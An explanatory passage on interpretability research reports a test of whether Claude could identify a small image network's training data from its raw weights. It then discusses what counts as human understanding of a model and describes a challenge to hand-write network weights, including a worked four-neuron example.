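A language model can read far more numbers than a person has patience for. Takehi and colleagues claimed in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit the weights of other networks. For example, they reported that it could name the game a small network had learned to play. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested only the claim about reading, using a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

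Ahmed trained small image-recognition networks with about 125,000 weights each. They were not transformers. He gave Claude every weight as text, rounded to three decimal places, with a description of the layers but no names for the outputs. Claude couldn't use a calculator, write code or run the network. It had to say what sort of images the network had learned to classify:

| Network's training images | Network's accuracy | Claude's answer |
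| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, a common set of vehicle and animal photos | 82–84% | CIFAR-10, with all 10 classes right when asked for them |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs in a different order | 82% | CIFAR-10, but with all nine pairs of classes it interpreted wrong |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 98% | Handwritten digits |
| Photos of fast food | 53–58% | CIFAR-10, for all three networks |
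| Satellite images of land | 99.6% | Animal photos, with none of the six classes right |

Claude did read some things correctly. It worked out that certain networks had stopped training after about three updates. When Ahmed reordered the CIFAR-10 outputs, Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but gave them the names of the animals that usually have those positions. In the satellite network, it correctly linked a green feature to an output, but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

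Claude's successes mostly came from the first and last layers, and in several answers it reported that it hadn't traced the layers between them. Ahmed concluded that Claude combined accurate local arithmetic with guesses based on famous datasets. Most of these tests were single runs, and following 125,000 weights without tools may be too much for any reader. Ahmed also cites *Weight Oracles*, in which Kabra and colleagues trained language models to read weights and let them use code. Those models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, so Claude's failures may not mean that machines in general can't read weights.

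A one-layer language model would be easier to read in one respect, because the inputs and outputs of its tables are real tokens. But a machine could also use those labels to guess that "Barack" promotes "Obama" without looking at the weights. A better test would be whether it can find connections that ordinary English doesn't suggest, such as the one that produces "keep it in bay" or the useless one from "IN" to "utions".

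### Whose understanding?

If a machine produced a correct account of a one-layer model, whether a person could then understand the model would depend on what counts as understanding and on how long the account is. For checking whether the model contains a particular mistake, a reliable yes or no from the machine might be enough, even if nobody could follow how the machine reached it.

Wilkenfeld holds that a description counts only if a person can use it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's machine-written functions are a modest example of explanations that meet this standard, because each is short enough to read and was tested on new text. Ninety megabytes of correct code would not meet it, because nobody could hold that much code in mind.

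Prediction is a good way to tell the two cases apart. If people can read a short account and then work out what the model will do on a new text, they have learned something about the model, but if they have to query the machine each time, they are in much the same position as someone who runs the model.

### Writing the weights by hand

People who understand a mechanism should also be able to build it. Based on this idea, one group of interpretability researchers has publicly challenged people to write the weights of a small network without training it and match the performance of a trained one. The network must memorize random facts, each a pair of input tokens and its label. The facts follow no pattern, so the network has to store every one. The researchers started with one-layer transformers but found that attention did little here beyond adding the two tokens' embeddings, so the challenge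 uses only a layer of neurons.

In their own solution, each label has a set of neurons that must all be inactive when that label is correct. Active neurons in the set lower the label's logit, so the correct label gets exactly zero and the others should get less. The same idea solves Shlegeris's four-string puzzle with four ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds two weights, one for each letter:

| Neuron | A | B | C | D | Lowers the logit of |
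| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | T |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | T |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | F |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | F |

For A and C, the sums are 0, 0, 2 and −2. Only neuron 3 is active, so T gets a logit of 0 and F gets −2. For A and D, only neuron 1 is active, and F gets the higher logit. The other two strings work the same way.

With many more facts, labels have to share neurons. If 90% accuracy is enough, the number of facts that the researchers' hand-written networks can store grows with size at about the same rate as in trained networks, but trained networks of the same size store nearly ten times as many. Writing only the input weights by hand and training the rest reduces the gap to about 3.5 times.

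Closing the gap completely wouldn't prove that the researchers understood the trained networks. The trained networks seem to recognize facts by which neurons are active, whereas the hand-written ones rely on which are inactive.
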